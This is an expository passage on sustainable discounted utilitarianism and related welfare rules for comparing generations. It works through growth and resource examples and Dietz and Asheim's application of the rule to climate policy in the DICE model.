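For example, suppose the present generation has 10 units of goods and the next has 12.5 of its own. Each unit that the present saves becomes 1.25 units for the next generation. During the next generation's lifetime, a one-time investment opportunity appears, and each unit put into it provides 2 units for every later generation, which has no other income. With δ = 0.6, SDU and DU both recommend the first of these streams:

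| Consumption | Equally good constant level under SDU |
|---|---|
| (8, 6, 18, 18, ...) | 10.0 |
| (7.1, 7.1, 18, 18, ...) | 9.9 |

The next generation ends up the poorest because it has the best opportunity to invest. The present generation could save more to help it, but each unit saved produces only 1.25 units, and SDU discounts the next generation by 0.6 because the present is also worse off than the future as a whole. A rule that applies DU only to non-decreasing streams would instead select the second stream, which is the best one without a decline.

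This example also limits a more general claim in the later paper, where Asheim writes that SDU does not let discounting disadvantage future generations, at least where capital has a positive net return, as it does in the models he considers. The return is positive throughout this example, yet discounting leaves the second generation worse off than the first. The result therefore requires both a positive return and some assurance that returns will not rise sharply later.

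SDU does guarantee that welfare, counted from each generation onwards, never declines. This follows from the formula, since the value of a stream never exceeds future welfare. In the example, welfare rises from the equivalent of 10 for everyone to 11.6 and then to 18, even though consumption falls from 8 to 6 on the way.

### A renewable resource

Asheim, Mitra and Tungodden applied SDU to a renewable resource. They found that if the stock starts at or above the level that gives the highest sustainable wellbeing, it never falls below that level on the optimal path.

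Suppose a forest with stock S grows by 0.8 × S × (1 − S/100) in each generation. Growth is greatest at a stock of 50, which can supply 20 units of timber to every generation. With δ = 0.6, DU runs the stock down towards 8.3, where the forest supplies only 6.1 units per generation. If the forest could never grow by more than two thirds per generation, even when it was very sparse, DU would run it down towards zero.

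SDU rules this out because the value of a stream cannot exceed future welfare. A society that starts with a stock of 50 can have 20 units forever, so its optimal path must be at least as good as that. If the stock later fell below 50, some generation would have to take less than 20 while the forest recovered, and later generations could not make up for this, because no stock can supply more than 20 forever. Welfare from then on would be lower than if every generation took 20. The whole stream would then also be worse than taking 20 forever, so the stock cannot fall below 50 on an optimal path.

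SDU does not protect a forest that people have already depleted. At a stock of 20, the forest can supply 12.8 units forever, and one more unit of standing timber would add 0.48 to each later harvest. Since this is less than two thirds, SDU recommends keeping the stock at 20 and never restoring it to 50. Two societies with the same technology and values can therefore have different harvests forever, 20 units in one and 12.8 in the other, only because the second started with fewer trees.

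Another problem arises if the forest starts at 80. The first generation could fell the surplus trees without reducing the 20 units available to each later generation, but SDU gives no weight to that extra consumption. The rule is therefore indifferent between using the surplus and wasting it, provided that later generations still get their 20. This does not happen in the two growth models, where people can invest any surplus.

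### The test in Asheim's later paper

Asheim extended the comparison to more rules and one more technology. He judged each rule by four properties. A rule is effective if it selects a single path that later generations have no reason to abandon, and non-wasteful if that path is efficient. It is flexible if growth responds to the technology, and sustainable if later generations are not worse off than the present one.

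The added technology is the AK model, in which each unit saved becomes A units in the next period, however much capital there is. Under DU, consumption changes by a factof (Aδ)^(1/η) per period, where η again measures how quickly marginal utility falls as consumption rises. SDU recommends the same growth if A is above 1/δ and constant consumption otherwise. With δ = 0.6 and logarithmic utility, for which η is 1, consumption grows by 80 per cent per generation under both rules when A is 3. When A is 1.5, it falls by 10 per cent per generation under DU and stays constant under SDU.

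| Rule | AK model | Ramsey's economy | Exhaustible resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undiscounted utilitarianism | Growth | Growth, or no best path | Growth, or no best path |
| DU | Growth or decline | Growth or decline | Eventual decline towards zero |
| SDU | Growth or constant consumption | Growth or constant consumption | Constant consumption, sometimes after growth |

Undiscounted utilitarianism does worse in these models than its critics usually suggest, because there is often no best path under it. In Ramsey's economy with output kᵃ, a best path exists only if η exceeds 1/a. In the resource model, η must exceed (1 − b)/(a − b), which is 4.5 in the example with a = 0.3 and b = 0.1. With η = 2, people would keep postponing consumption to build up capital, and they could always improve on the resulting path by consuming a little more.

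SDU has all four properties in every case Asheim considers. This is limited evidence for the rule, because he and Mitra designed it to be sustainable and the test leaves out cases such as the one-time investment opportunity. The test also cannot show that SDU is better than every alternative, since rank-discounted utilitarianism passes too. Zuber and Asheim (2011) found that this second rule leads to sustainable policies in two standard growth models. The two rules recommend the same paths in all of Asheim's models, even though only rank-discounted utilitarianism treats generations equally. The growth results therefore support a family of rules, and choosing between them requires looking at the axioms or at other cases.

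### The growth that SDU gives up

The obvious objection to SDU is that it stops growth while large and lasting gains are still available. In the economy with initial capital of 36, every generation consumes 24 under SDU. Suppose instead that each of the first thirteen generations saved one unit. The first four would consume 23, 23.3, 23.7 and just under 24. Every later generation would consume more than 24, and each from the fourteenth on would consume 28. Both SDU and DU reject this plan. Yet four generations would lose at most about 4 per cent of their consumption, none of them would be poor, and infinitely many people would gain, so it is hard to see how rejecting the plan is fairer between generations.

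Where growth levels off depends heavily on δ. For the economy that starts with capital of 1 and output of 4, the results are:

| δ | First generation consumes | Consumption approaches |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 or lower | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 0.6 | 3.1 | 12 |
| 0.8 | 2.3 | 32 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 72 |

At the lowest values of the discount factor δ, SDU recommends the same path as maximin, and a poor society stays poor. When δ is 0.9, the first generation saves more than half its income for descendants who will be up to forty times as rich. As δ approaches 1, the SDU path approaches the undiscounted path wherever an undiscounted path exists.

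Defenders usually reply to the objection by citing Rawls's and Arrow's concern about excessive saving. As the table shows, a lower δ reduces both the first generation's sacrifice and the inequality between generations. This reply is good for the economy that starts with output of 4, but weaker for the one that starts with 24, where no generation is poor and the sacrifices are small. The axioms allow a defender to choose a higher δ for rich societies, but this would mean giving up the constant discount factor that defines SDU.

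SDU does not limit inequality in every economy. In the AK model with A = 3, the return never falls, so growth never stops, and after ten generations consumption is more than 350 times its initial level. In the other models, inequality is limited only because returns fall to ρ. If technical progress kept returns high, SDU would allow unlimited inequality in favor of later generations, just as DU would.

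The economist John Roemer has proposed maximizing present wellbeing on the condition that wellbeing rises at a fixed rate forever. Asheim shows that no path meets this condition in Ramsey's economy or the resource model if the rate is above zero, because returns eventually become too low. He still draws on Roemer's reason for wanting growth, that a generation may choose not to insist on being as well off as its descendants, and suggests that δ could reflect how much people are willing to sacrifice for them. This would make SDU easier to accept, but it would also change the rule's purpose. If people willingly saved more than SDU recommends, the result would rank as worse under the rule, even though everyone who lost had agreed to it.

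Willingness to save does not determine δ by itself, either. In the AK model with A = 3, growth of 80 per cent per generation is optimal both if δ is 0.6 and η is 1 and if δ is 0.8 and η is about 1.5. If A drops to 1.5, growth stops under the first pair of values but continues at 13 per cent per generation under the second. Asheim points out that judgments about the right growth rate at two different levels of productivity would therefore determine both δ and η. This procedure is more definite than undiscounted utilitarianism, which Asheim and Buchholz showed could justify many different paths, but it relies on people having firm views about how fast an economy should grow under conditions they have never experienced.

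## The climate application: population, uncertainty and results

The growth models assume a constant population and a known future, but the real population is changing, and it is uncertain how far the planet will warm and how much damage this will do. Dietz and Asheim (2012), in *Climate policy under sustainable discounted utilitarianism*, extended SDU to handle a changing population and uncertainty, then applied it in a standard model of the climate and the economy. Emission cuts were worth far more under SDU than under DU, but almost all of the difference came from a small share of the possible futures.

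### Counting people as well as generations

When population changes, a rule must specify whether a larger generation counts for more. Dietz and Asheim multiply the utility of an average person by the number of people alive, which is the classical utilitarian approach and the usual practice in climate economics. The main alternative, average utilitarianism, is based only on utility per person.

Multiplication alone would not work for SDU, because the rule compares present utility with future welfare. A future with ten billion people would seem better than a present with five billion even if every person in it were worse off. Dietz and Asheim therefore divide by the number of people, discounted in the same way as their utility. Let Nₜ be the population in period t, U(cₜ) the utility of a person with average consumption, and β the ordinary discount factor. The discounted number of present and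 future people is

Sₜ = Nₜ + βNₜ₊₁ + β²Nₜ₊₂ + ...

DU welfare is then the discounted sum of everyone's utility divided by Sₜ. People alive in period t have a share Nₜ/Sₜ of the total weight, and everyone after them has the rest. That remaining share is the population-adjusted discount factor:

δₜ = 1 − Nₜ/Sₜ = βSₜ₊₁/Sₜ

It takes the place of the constant δ in the SDU formula:

Wₜ = (1 − δₜ)U(cₜ) + δₜWₜ₊₁ if U(cₜ) is at or below Wₜ₊₁

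Wₜ = Wₜ₊₁ if U(cₜ) is above Wₜ₊₁

The weights still add up to 1, whatever happens to population.

Suppose β is 0.6 and population doubles after the present generation, then stays constant. With the present population as the unit, S₀ = 1 + 2 × (0.6 + 0.36 + ...) = 4. The present generation has a quarter of the total weight, so δ₀ is 0.75 instead of 0.6. From the next generation on, the factor is 0.6. If population instead grew steadily by 20 per cent per generation, the factor would be 0.72 throughout.

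| Population | δ₀ | (4, 10, 10, ...), DU and SDU | (10, 4, 4, ...), DU | (10, 4, 4, ...), SDU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.60 | 7.6 | 6.4 | 4 |
| Doubles once | 0.75 | 8.5 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Halves once | 0.43 | 6.6 | 7.4 | 4 |

Population growth makes both rules more favorable to a richer future. If the future is poorer, population has no effect on SDU here, because SDU gives no weight to a better-off present, however many people live in it. For example, a billion people at 10 followed by generations of a thousand people at 4 would have an SDU value of 4. Cases like this further weaken the utilitarian defence of HEF.

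Dividing by Sₜ doesn't affect how DU ranks policies as long as every policy leads to the same population, which Dietz and Asheim assume. If a policy changed the number of people, the formula would be closer to average utilitarianism, since adding people with below-average utility would lower its value. This matters most for policies that affect whether later people exist. It also matters a little in Dietz and Asheim's study, where future population is uncertain, because a possible future with twelve billion people gets no more weight than one with six billion, although a classical utilitarian would give it more.

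### When to average over possible futures

A policy with uncertain effects can lead to many different utility streams, and SDU can be applied before or after averaging across them. Ex post evaluation calculates the SDU value of each possible stream and then takes the probability-weighted average of these values. Ex ante evaluation first takes the probability-weighted average of each generation's utility across the possible streams and then applies SDU to those averages. Dietz and Asheim use the ex post method.

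Suppose the present generation has 5 under two policies. A safe policy gives every later generation 5.2, while a risky one gives them all either 10 or 2, with equal probability. With δ = 0.6 the values are:

| Policy | DU | SDU, ex ante | SDU, ex post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5.12 | 5.12 | 5.12 |
| Risky | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.0 |

Under the risky policy, the later generations have 6 on average, which is more than the present has. Because there is no decline on average, ex ante SDU ranks the policies as DU does. Ex post SDU assigns the good history a value of 8 and the bad one a value of 2, so it ranks the safe policy higher.

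Ex post SDU is more cautious because changes in future welfare count for more below the present level than above it. With δ = 0.6, an extra unit of future welfare adds 0.6 to the value of a history in which the future is better off than the present, and 1 if the future is worse off. This resembles loss aversion, with the present standard of living as the reference point. Under DU, the factor is 0.6 in both cases, so the order of averaging makes no difference.

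Dietz and Asheim defend the ex post method by arguing that the people born in a badly damaged world would be different individuals from those born in a world where climate change turned out to be mild. Nobody faces a gamble between the two lives, so there is no individual expected utility for an ex ante evaluation to reflect. This argument is persuasive for people born a century from now, but less so for the next few decades, when most of the people at risk are already alive. Dietz and Asheim acknowledge that they set this complication aside.

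An example with δ = 0.5 illustrates a drawback of the ex post method. Policy A gives every period a utility of 1. Policy B also gives 1 in periods 0, 1 and 2, but from period 3 it gives either 5 forever or 0 forever, with equal probability.

| Date of evaluation | A | B if the outcome is good | B if the outcome is bad | B on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Period 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
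| Period 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |

The rule favors A in period 0 but B by period 2, even though no one has learned anything new. In the bad outcome, the rule gives no weight to the utility enjoyed in the early periods, and less of that utility remains as time passes. DU ranks B above A from the start and assigns B a value of about 1.19.

This is a serious loss for SDU. Independent Future was one of the axioms behind the rule, and it was appealing because it gave later generations no reason to abandon the plan. Dietz and Asheim note that a planner could restore consistency by considering earlier generations' utility, but today's choices would then depend on how well off past generations were.

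They leave open whether axioms can justify either method. Kitti (2018), in *Sustainable social choice under risk*, later derived a class of rules for uncertain futures that avoid dictatorship by the present or the future. Those rules rank sequences of probability distributions, one for each date. Ex post SDU also depends on which outcomes at different dates occur in the same history, so Kitti's result leaves the question open.

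### The climate model

Dietz and Asheim used the 2007 version of DICE, a model built by the economist William Nordhaus. In DICE, the world economy produces output from capital and labour and emits carbon dioxide, which accumulates and raises the global temperature. Warming then reduces output. Society can spend some of its output on cutting emissions. The model runs in ten-year steps from 2005 to 2395, and Dietz and Asheim assume that consumption stays at its 2395 level forever after.

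They made eight of the model's parameters uncertain:

| Parameter | Centre of the distribution | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Initial productivity growth | 0.92% a year | 0.4 points |
| Eventual world population | 8.6 billion | 1.9 billion |
| Change in emissions per unit of output | −0.7% a year | 0.2 points |
| Total fossil fuel resources | 6,000 billion tons of carbon | 1,200 billion tons |
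| Price of a technology that eliminates emissions | $1,170 per ton of carbon | $468 |
| Carbon transfer from the air to the upper ocean, per decade | 0.189 | 0.017 |
| Climate sensitivity | 3°C | 0.39 (in logarithms) |
| Damage coefficient | 0.082 | 0.028 |

Most of these distributions come from Nordhaus, but Dietz and Asheim changed the last two. Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. Nordhaus gave it a normal distribution, under which the probability of a value above 6.3°C is about 0.1 per cent. In several of the estimates that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change collected in 2007, this probability is 5 to 10 per cent. Dietz and Asheim used a lognormal distribution, which has a longer upper tail and raises the probability to 3 per cent. Their distribution implies about a 0.1 per cent chance of a sensitivity above 10°C, which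 the economist Martin Weitzman thought had a 1 per cent chance.

Nordhaus had also made damage depend on temperature and its square. This fits estimates for warming of up to about 3°C, but gives implausibly mild results beyond that. It takes about 18°C of warming to destroy half of output. Dietz and Asheim added a term that is tiny at low temperatures and grows very fast at high ones. The share of output that remains after T degrees of warming is

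1 / (1 + α₁T + α₂T² + (α₃T)⁷)

where α₃ is the uncertain damage coefficient. (Their printed formula has α₃ outside the seventh power, but only this version produces the losses they report.)

| Damage function | Output lost at 5°C | Warming at which half of output is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | 6% | About 18°C |
| α₃ at its mean | 7% | About 11°C |
| α₃ three standard deviations above its mean | 25% | 6°C |

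Even with these changes, consumption falls only if damage grows very quickly. Without climate damage, average consumption in DICE rises from $6,667 in 2005 to $26,159 in 2105 and over $80,000 in 2205. Between 2105 and 2205 it grows by about 12 per cent a decade, so damage has to destroy more than a tenth of the remaining output within ten years to reverse the growth. Under the mean damage function, that would require extraordinarily fast warming. In the worst case in the table, warming from 5°C to 6°C destroys about a third of the remaining output, so consumption falls if that warming takes less than about 36 years.

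### What two emission targets are worth

Dietz and Asheim compared business as usual with limiting the concentration of carbon dioxide to 560 parts per million, twice its pre-industrial level, or to 420, one and a half times that level. They ran each policy through 1,000 draws of values for the eight parameters. The utility discount rate was 2 per cent a year, which makes β about 0.82 per decade, and people saved a fixed 22 per cent of output.

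The results are reported as changes in the stationary equivalent, the constant level of consumption that is exactly as good as a given stream. This converts welfare into an amount of consumption. The usual shortcut, dividing the change in welfare by the value of one extra unit of consumption, is accurate only for small changes, and some of the draws involve enormous ones.

In their study η is 2, which means that utility can be written as −1/c. A stream with a welfare of −0.5 therefore has a stationary equivalent of 2. The following examples use this utility function with a constant population and δ = 0.6:

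| Consumption | Stationary equivalent, DU | Stationary equivalent, SDU |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 4, 3, 8, 8, ...) | 1.87 | 1.87 |
| (1, 4, 2, 2, ...) | 1.56 | 1.43 |
| (1, 4, 0.5, 0.5, ...) | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The first stream falls only temporarily, and the two rules give the same result because future welfare stays above each generation's own utility. The second falls permanently, but to a level above where it started, and the rules differ by less than a tenth. They differ greatly only in the third, where later generations end up poorer than the first generation.

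In the climate model, the probability that consumption falls from one decade to the next was very small under all three policies. Dietz and Asheim plot it up to 2205 on a scale that stops at 9 per cent. The policies barely differed for the first hundred years. In some draws, climate damage was so severe that consumption fell regardless of emissions. In others, productivity declined for reasons unrelated to the climate. The distribution they use for productivity growth gives roughly a 1 per cent chance that productivity is already shrinking at the start. In the 22nd century, the probability of falling consumption rose clearly under business as usual but stayed roughly level under the two targets.

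These small probabilities had a large effect on SDU's valuation. The changes in the stationary equivalent, compared with business as usual, were:

| Target | Rule | 5th percentile | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 560 ppm | SDU | −0.13% | 4.70% | 0.72% |
| 560 ppm | DU | −0.14% | 0.20% | 0.67% |
| 420 ppm | SDU | −1.69% | 3.83% | 0.51% |
| 420 ppm | DU | −1.70% | −0.67% | 0.41% |

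The mean gain from the milder target is more than twenty times as large under SDU as under DU. The stricter target makes things worse under DU but better under SDU. The percentiles, however, are almost the same under both rules, so the choice of rule makes little difference in a typical draw.

Under SDU, the mean is far above the 95th percentile, so the best 5 per cent of draws must show an average gain of at least 80 per cent. Nearly the whole result comes from fewer than fifty draws out of a thousand, in which business as usual ends in disaster and the policy mostly prevents it.

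SDU also does not strengthen the case for the stricter target over the milder one. Switching from DU to SDU adds 4.5 percentage points to the mean gain from each, so the stricter target's gain is 0.87 points smaller under both rules. This suggests that the milder target already prevents most of the disasters that either target can prevent. Dietz and Asheim emphasize that SDU can support aggressive cuts. This is true when the alternative is business as usual, but at a discount rate of 2 per cent their figures give no reason to tighten the target from 560 to 420.

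### Where the gap comes from

SDU ignores the cost of emission cuts to the present in any draw where the present turns out to be better off than the future. This sounds like the main reason for the gap, but such draws are rare, and in all the others the present's costs count as they do under DU. Most of the gap comes from the benefits. When consumption collapses permanently to below all earlier levels, the loss counts in full under SDU, however late it begins. Under DU with a discount rate of 2 per cent a year and a constant population, its weight depends on the date:

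| Start of the permanent collapse | Weight of everything after it, DU | Weight of everything after it, SDU |
|---|---|---|
| After 100 years | 14% | 100% |
| After 200 years | 2% | 100% |
| After 390 years | 0.04% | 100% |

The last row corresponds to 2395, the final decade in the model. The SDU value of a stream can never exceed future welfare at any later date, so consumption in 2395 caps the SDU value of every draw. Dietz and Asheim assume that this level of consumption lasts forever. The assumption makes almost no difference to DU but can determine the SDU value of a whole history, and it rests on a projection of the economy in the 24th century. If a damaged society could recover after 2395, the SDU value of that draw would be higher, and the benefit of preventing the damage would be smaller under SDU.

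The gap between SDU and DU disappears in any draw where consumption never falls. It also disappears when the discount rate is zero, because the weight on any particular generation then shrinks to nothing and both rules depend only on the permanent level of consumption after 2395. At that rate the gain is about 33 per cent for the milder target and 95 per cent for the stricter one, which reverses their order. As the rate increases, the gains fall quickly at first under both rules. Dietz and Asheim tested rates of up to 5 per cent a year. Both targets remained worthwhile under SDU, but under DU even the milder one eventually did slightly more harm than good.

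In the debate that followed the 2006 *Stern Review* on the economics of climate change, support for strong action seemed to depend on a utility discount rate close to zero. Applying such a rate to all investment would require heavy saving, as Arrow and Rawls feared. Sustainable discounted utilitarianism (SDU) allows someone to keep a rate of 2 or 3 per cent for ordinary investment and still value protection against a lasting decline. This is an advantage, but the argument then shifts to the probability of catastrophe, which is no easier to agree on than the discount rate.

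DU responds to a fall in consumption because the Ramsey rule lowers the discount rate on money when people will be poorer. But a decline that starts two centuries from now comes after two centuries of growth, and DU still multiplies the resulting loss of utility by 0.02.

### The best path for emissions

Dietz and Asheim also searched for the best policy under each rule, letting both the savings rate and the emission control rate (the fraction of emissions that society prevents) vary over time. Because there were so many choices to make, they reduced the number of draws to 250 and used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best solutions found so far. They chose the control rate only up to 2245, by which time it is close to 100 per cent.

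The control rate was at least as high under SDU as under DU in every decade, and considerably higher in the second half of the 21st century and in the 22nd. Annual emissions still grew for at least a hundred years under both rules, but more slowly than under business as usual. They would peak sooner with a lower discount rate.

SDU thus raised the recommended level of abatement only slightly at the start and by more later on. One likely reason is that the technology for eliminating emissions is very expensive at first in DICE and becomes cheaper. The exact path is less certain than the overall direction, because a sample of 250 futures contains only two or three of the important disasters if they occur in 1 per cent of futures. Dietz and Asheim did, however, match the sample's statistics to those of the larger one.

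### What average consumption leaves out

DICE has a single average consumer for the whole world, so Dietz and Asheim's results show a decline only when average consumption falls. Suppose nine tenths of the population go from 10 to 20 while the poorest tenth go from 5 to 3. The average rises from 9.5 to 18.3, so under SDU, as under DU, the future counts as better off. Manski similarly criticizes climate models that measure welfare by discounted world product for ignoring how consumption is distributed among people alive at the same time.

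Dietz and Asheim expect SDU to matter much more in models that separate groups. They mention farmers in marginal regions of Africa and coastal communities in South and Southeast Asia, who could be worse off than people are today unless others compensate them. But they do not run such a model, and SDU by itself has no rule for combining the streams of different groups. They suggest extended rank-discounted utilitarianism as an alternative.

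Climate economists have mostly moved away from correcting for inequality between regions. Zito Guerriero, Kapeller and Ankel-Peters (2026), in *Normative aspects in modeling the urgency of climate policy*, reviewed 515 studies that estimate the social cost of carbon, the damage from one extra ton of carbon dioxide. Fewer than 5 per cent of those published from 2020 to 2025 used equity weights, which give more weight to a dollar of damage when the victim is poor. They also point out that most applications of the Ramsey rule assume positive growth, which excludes the futures in which SDU would make a difference.

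Another limitation is that the model's periods are decades, while SDU is a rule for generations. Most people alive in one decade are still alive in the next, so a single discount rate has to represent both people's impatience about their own lives and society's attitude to its descendants. Like the rest of the literature, Dietz and Asheim do not separate the two. They argue that the length of a period makes no difference to SDU if the discount factor changes with it.

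They also use the same parameter, η, for aversion to inequality between generations and aversion to risk. A higher η gives more weight to disasters but less to future gains when consumption is growing, so its net effect could be to strengthen or weaken climate policy. In *Discounting, beyond Utilitarianism*, Fleurbaey and Zuber propose a class of rules that separates attitudes to inequality from attitudes to risk.

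Some evidence suggests that ordinary people share the concern behind SDU. In a questionnaire study, *Discounting, climate and sustainability* (2014), respondents disliked consumption paths that overshoot or fluctuate, a dislike the standard welfare function fails to capture. SDU penalizes a path that rises and then falls permanently, but it would not explain a dislike of temporary dips, which it often treats exactly as DU does.

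### Later climate models

Few climate economists seem to have taken up SDU. The bibliographic database IDEAS lists several dozen works that cite the working-paper version of *Climate Policy under Sustainable Discounted Utilitarianism*. None has the rule's name in its title, though some may use the rule in the text. Several of these works apply other rules that favor the worse off. *Specifications of Social Welfare in Economic Studies of Climate Policy* (Botzen and van den Bergh, 2014) surveys the alternatives and finds that the choice of rule can change the best policy, especially when the impacts are uncertain.

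The closest later experiment used a rule that Chichilnisky proposed to meet her two conditions against dictatorship. The rule adds DU's discounted sum, weighted by α, to utility in the far future, weighted by 1 − α. Botzen, van den Bergh and Chichilnisky (2017), in *Climate policy without intertemporal dictatorship*, applied it in DICE, using utility in 2200 to represent the far future. The best policy let the temperature rise by about 3.5°C under standard discounting and by about 1°C less without discounting.

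Botzen and colleagues' results were very sensitive to the damage function and to climate sensitivity, but most of all to α. With equal weights on the far future and each of the model's periods, the best policy was the same as under standard discounting. It became slightly stricter when α was one billionth. When α was a hundredth of that, the best policy was to eliminate all emissions by 2015, which kept warming to about 1°C. Botzen and colleagues found no clear way to choose α. SDU avoids this problem because the only new information it needs is whether the future is worse off. However, they set every uncertain parameter to its expected value, and if consumption keeps growing in such a model, SDU would give the same policy as DU.

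Nordhaus's model has changed since 2012. *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2023) made major revisions to its treatment of carbon and climate. A summary of the same title by the asset manager Mirova also lists new damage estimates, better accounting for risk and the inclusion of other greenhouse gases. The revised model, DICE-2023, has a discount rate that varies over time, partly because uncertainty about growth is a reason to save more as a precaution. This brings DU a little closer to SDU because it discounts distant losses at a lower rate, though it still discounts them.

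*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) adds an artificial intelligence sector to DICE-2023 that affects growth, emissions, mitigation and adaptation. It keeps the discounted, population-weighted sum of utilities and tests three other discount rates. Faster growth would make a fall in consumption less likely, but higher emissions would make it more likely. Someone applying SDU to this model would therefore need to know how the two effects combine in its worst cases.

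These revisions do not settle whether a lasting decline is more or less likely than it seemed in 2012. A higher central estimate of damage would raise the social cost of carbon under DU but could leave the gap between the rules almost unchanged. If the squared term in Nordhaus's original damage function were twice as large, for example, 5°C of warming would cost about 12 per cent of output, or roughly one decade's growth, instead of 6 per cent. The gap depends on the chance of extreme warming and on how much of the economy would survive it. Dietz and Asheim described estimates of damage at such temperatures as largely guesswork, and a new estimate for 3°C does little to reduce that uncertainty.

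## Other criteria that protect worse-off generations

SDU protects later generations against a lasting decline, but it does not treat generations equally, and it often gives no weight to gains for a better-off present generation, even when those gains harm no one. Three other rules combine discounting with protection for the worse off. Rank-discounted utilitarianism sorts generations from worst off to best off and discounts by position in that order instead of by date. The mixed Bentham–Rawls criterion averages the DU value of a stream with the utility of its worst-off generation. The no-decline rule discards every stream in which any generation is worse off than the one before it, then chooses among the rest by DU.

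With δ = 0.6 and equal weights in the mixed criterion, the values of three streams are:

| Stream | DU | SDU | Rank-discounted | Mixed | No-decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 5, 6, 6, ...) | 3.76 | 3.76 | 3.76 | 2.38 | 3.76 |
| (5, 1, 6, 6, ...) | 4.40 | 4.00 | 3.76 | 2.70 | Ruled out |
| (5, 4, 3, 3, ...) | 4.04 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.52 | Ruled out |

Utility never falls in the first stream, so ranking generations from worst off to best off puts them in date order, and no generation is better off than the future after it. All the rules except the mixed criterion therefore match DU. The mixed criterion averages 3.76 with 1, the utility of the worst-off generation.

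In (5, 1, 6, 6, ...), the first two generations have changed places. DU now gives the larger weight to the richer of the two, which raises the value to 4.40. SDU ignores the present generation because its welfare of 5 exceeds future welfare, which is 4. Rank-discounting gives the most weight to the poorest generation regardless of when it lives, so the value stays at 3.76. It also still counts the generation at 5, which is poorer than those at 6. Raising that generation to 5.5 would add 0.12 under rank-discounting and nothing under SDU.

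In (5, 4, 3, 3, ...), infinitely many generations are poorer than the first two, and SDU and rank-discounting give those two no weight. The mixed criterion still gives them weight through DU. It ranks this stream above the other two streams because no generation in it has less than 3. SDU and rank-discounting rank it last.

### Ruling out any decline

The no-decline rule is the simplest of the three. In the two standard growth models, it selects the same path as SDU and rank-discounting. Zuber and Asheim prove this for rank-discounting using a 1991 result by Asheim, which identifies the best non-decreasing path in Ramsey's economy. Finite Anonymity and Strong Pareto also lend the rule some support, since together they exclude any decline when capital is productive.

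Outside those models, the no-decline rule can be very crude. It rejects (5, 4.99, 100, 100, ...) because of the 0.01 drop between the first two generations, and would choose (1, 1, 1, ...) if that were the only alternative. SDU values the two streams at 39.2 and 1. The rule can also require waste. Suppose every generation has 4, and a new drug could raise the present generation to 10 without affecting anyone else. SDU is indifferent to the drug, but the no-decline rule forbids it because the next generation would be worse off than the present one.

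When every available stream declines at some point, the rule cannot rank them. This is a serious limitation for climate policy, because in some of Dietz and Asheim's simulated futures, consumption fell whatever society did about emissions.

Its advantage over SDU is that people can check it without calculating welfare over an infinite future. Someone might prefer it as a constraint on long-term plans in an economy that can save, where a decline is always avoidable and surplus goods need not go to waste. It is a poor choice for comparing a short list of imperfect policies.

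### Averaging with the worst-off generation

Under the mixed criterion, a fall in the lowest level of utility counts heavily but can still be outweighed. Alvarez-Cuadrado and Long (2007), in *A Mixed Bentham-Rawls Criterion for Intergenerational Equity*, give a stream the value

W = (1 − θ) × (DU value) + θ × (utility of the worst-off generation)

where θ lies between 0 and 1. Jeremy Bentham's name stands for adding up utilities, and Rawls's for special concern with the worst off.

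The rule is meant to replace Chichilnisky's, which adds utility in the far future to discounted utilitarianism. In many growth models, her rule has no best path. Society eventually has to move to the capital stock that is best for the far future, but it can always do slightly better by waiting a little longer. Replacing far-future utility with the utility of the worst-off generation removes this incentive to delay.

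Alvarez-Cuadrado and Long defend the rule with a version of Rawls's original position, in which people choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society. The parties here represent family lines. A family resembles a single person, who may reasonably discount their own future. But it is also a succession of different people, and the least fortunate of them have a special claim. This explains why both terms belong in the formula, but not how large θ should be.

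The meaning of θ depends on the scale of the DU term. Alvarez-Cuadrado and Long do not multiply the discounted sum by 1 − δ, so the discount weights add up to much more than 1. Their simulations use a discount rate of 5 per cent per period and set θ to one half. On the scale used in the table above, this puts a weight of about 5 per cent on the worst-off generation and 95 per cent on DU.

Even this small weight can have a large effect. One simulation models a renewable resource, such as a forest, that people value both for its harvest and for its own sake. The stock starts at its natural maximum of 12,000 units. Under DU it falls towards 3,000, while under maximin it falls to 8,000, the level that gives the highest sustainable utility. Under the mixed criterion it falls for 120 periods and then stays at about 5,400. Periods from then on carry only about a quarter of one per cent of the total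 weight in the discounted sum, so the 5 per cent weight on the lowest level of utility matters far more to the people alive then.

If the stock instead starts at 1,500, it can grow only if the first generation accepts lower utility. Later generations can then accept the same level without lowering the minimum further, so utility stays constant for about 18 periods before society follows an ordinary DU path up to 3,000. The first generation consumes about 50 per cent of the eventual level, compared with 43 per cent under DU. *The MBR intertemporal choice criterion and Rawls' just savings principle* proves more generally that the gap between the poorest and richest generations is smaller under the mixed criterion than under DU.

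The mixed criterion satisfies Strong Pareto, which gives it one clear advantage over SDU. When someone gains and nobody loses, the DU part of the formula rises and the other part cannot fall. A drug that helps only a rich present generation therefore has some value under the mixed criterion.

For the same reason, the criterion violates HEF. With equal weights and δ = 0.6, it is indifferent between (10, 4, 4, ...) and (8, 4.5, 4.5, ...), which both have a value of 5.2. If the present generation's sacrifice of 2 raised later generations only to 4.4, the criterion would reject it. With these parameters, it accepts a sacrifice by a better-off present generation for a poorer future only if the permanent gain is at least a quarter of the loss. DU requires a gain of at least two thirds of the loss, while HEF sets no minimum.

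A larger problem is that the extra protection covers only the lowest level in the whole stream. Suppose the present generation has 1 whatever happens, and society has to choose between these futures:

| Stream | SDU | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 10, 2, 2, ...) | 1.6 | 2.26 |
| (1, 4, 4, 4, ...) | 2.8 | 1.90 |

Both streams have a minimum of 1, so the mixed criterion ranks them by DU and lets the second generation live well at the expense of all later ones. SDU was designed to prevent this kind of outcome. It could easily arise in a society that starts poor and becomes rich, since later generations would have no more protection than under DU unless they would otherwise become poorer than their earliest ancestors.

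The second generation would also have reason to abandon the plan, because once it leaves the first generation out of the calculation, 4 for everyone is worth 4 and (10, 2, 2, ...) is worth 3.6. Under SDU, the two generations agree.

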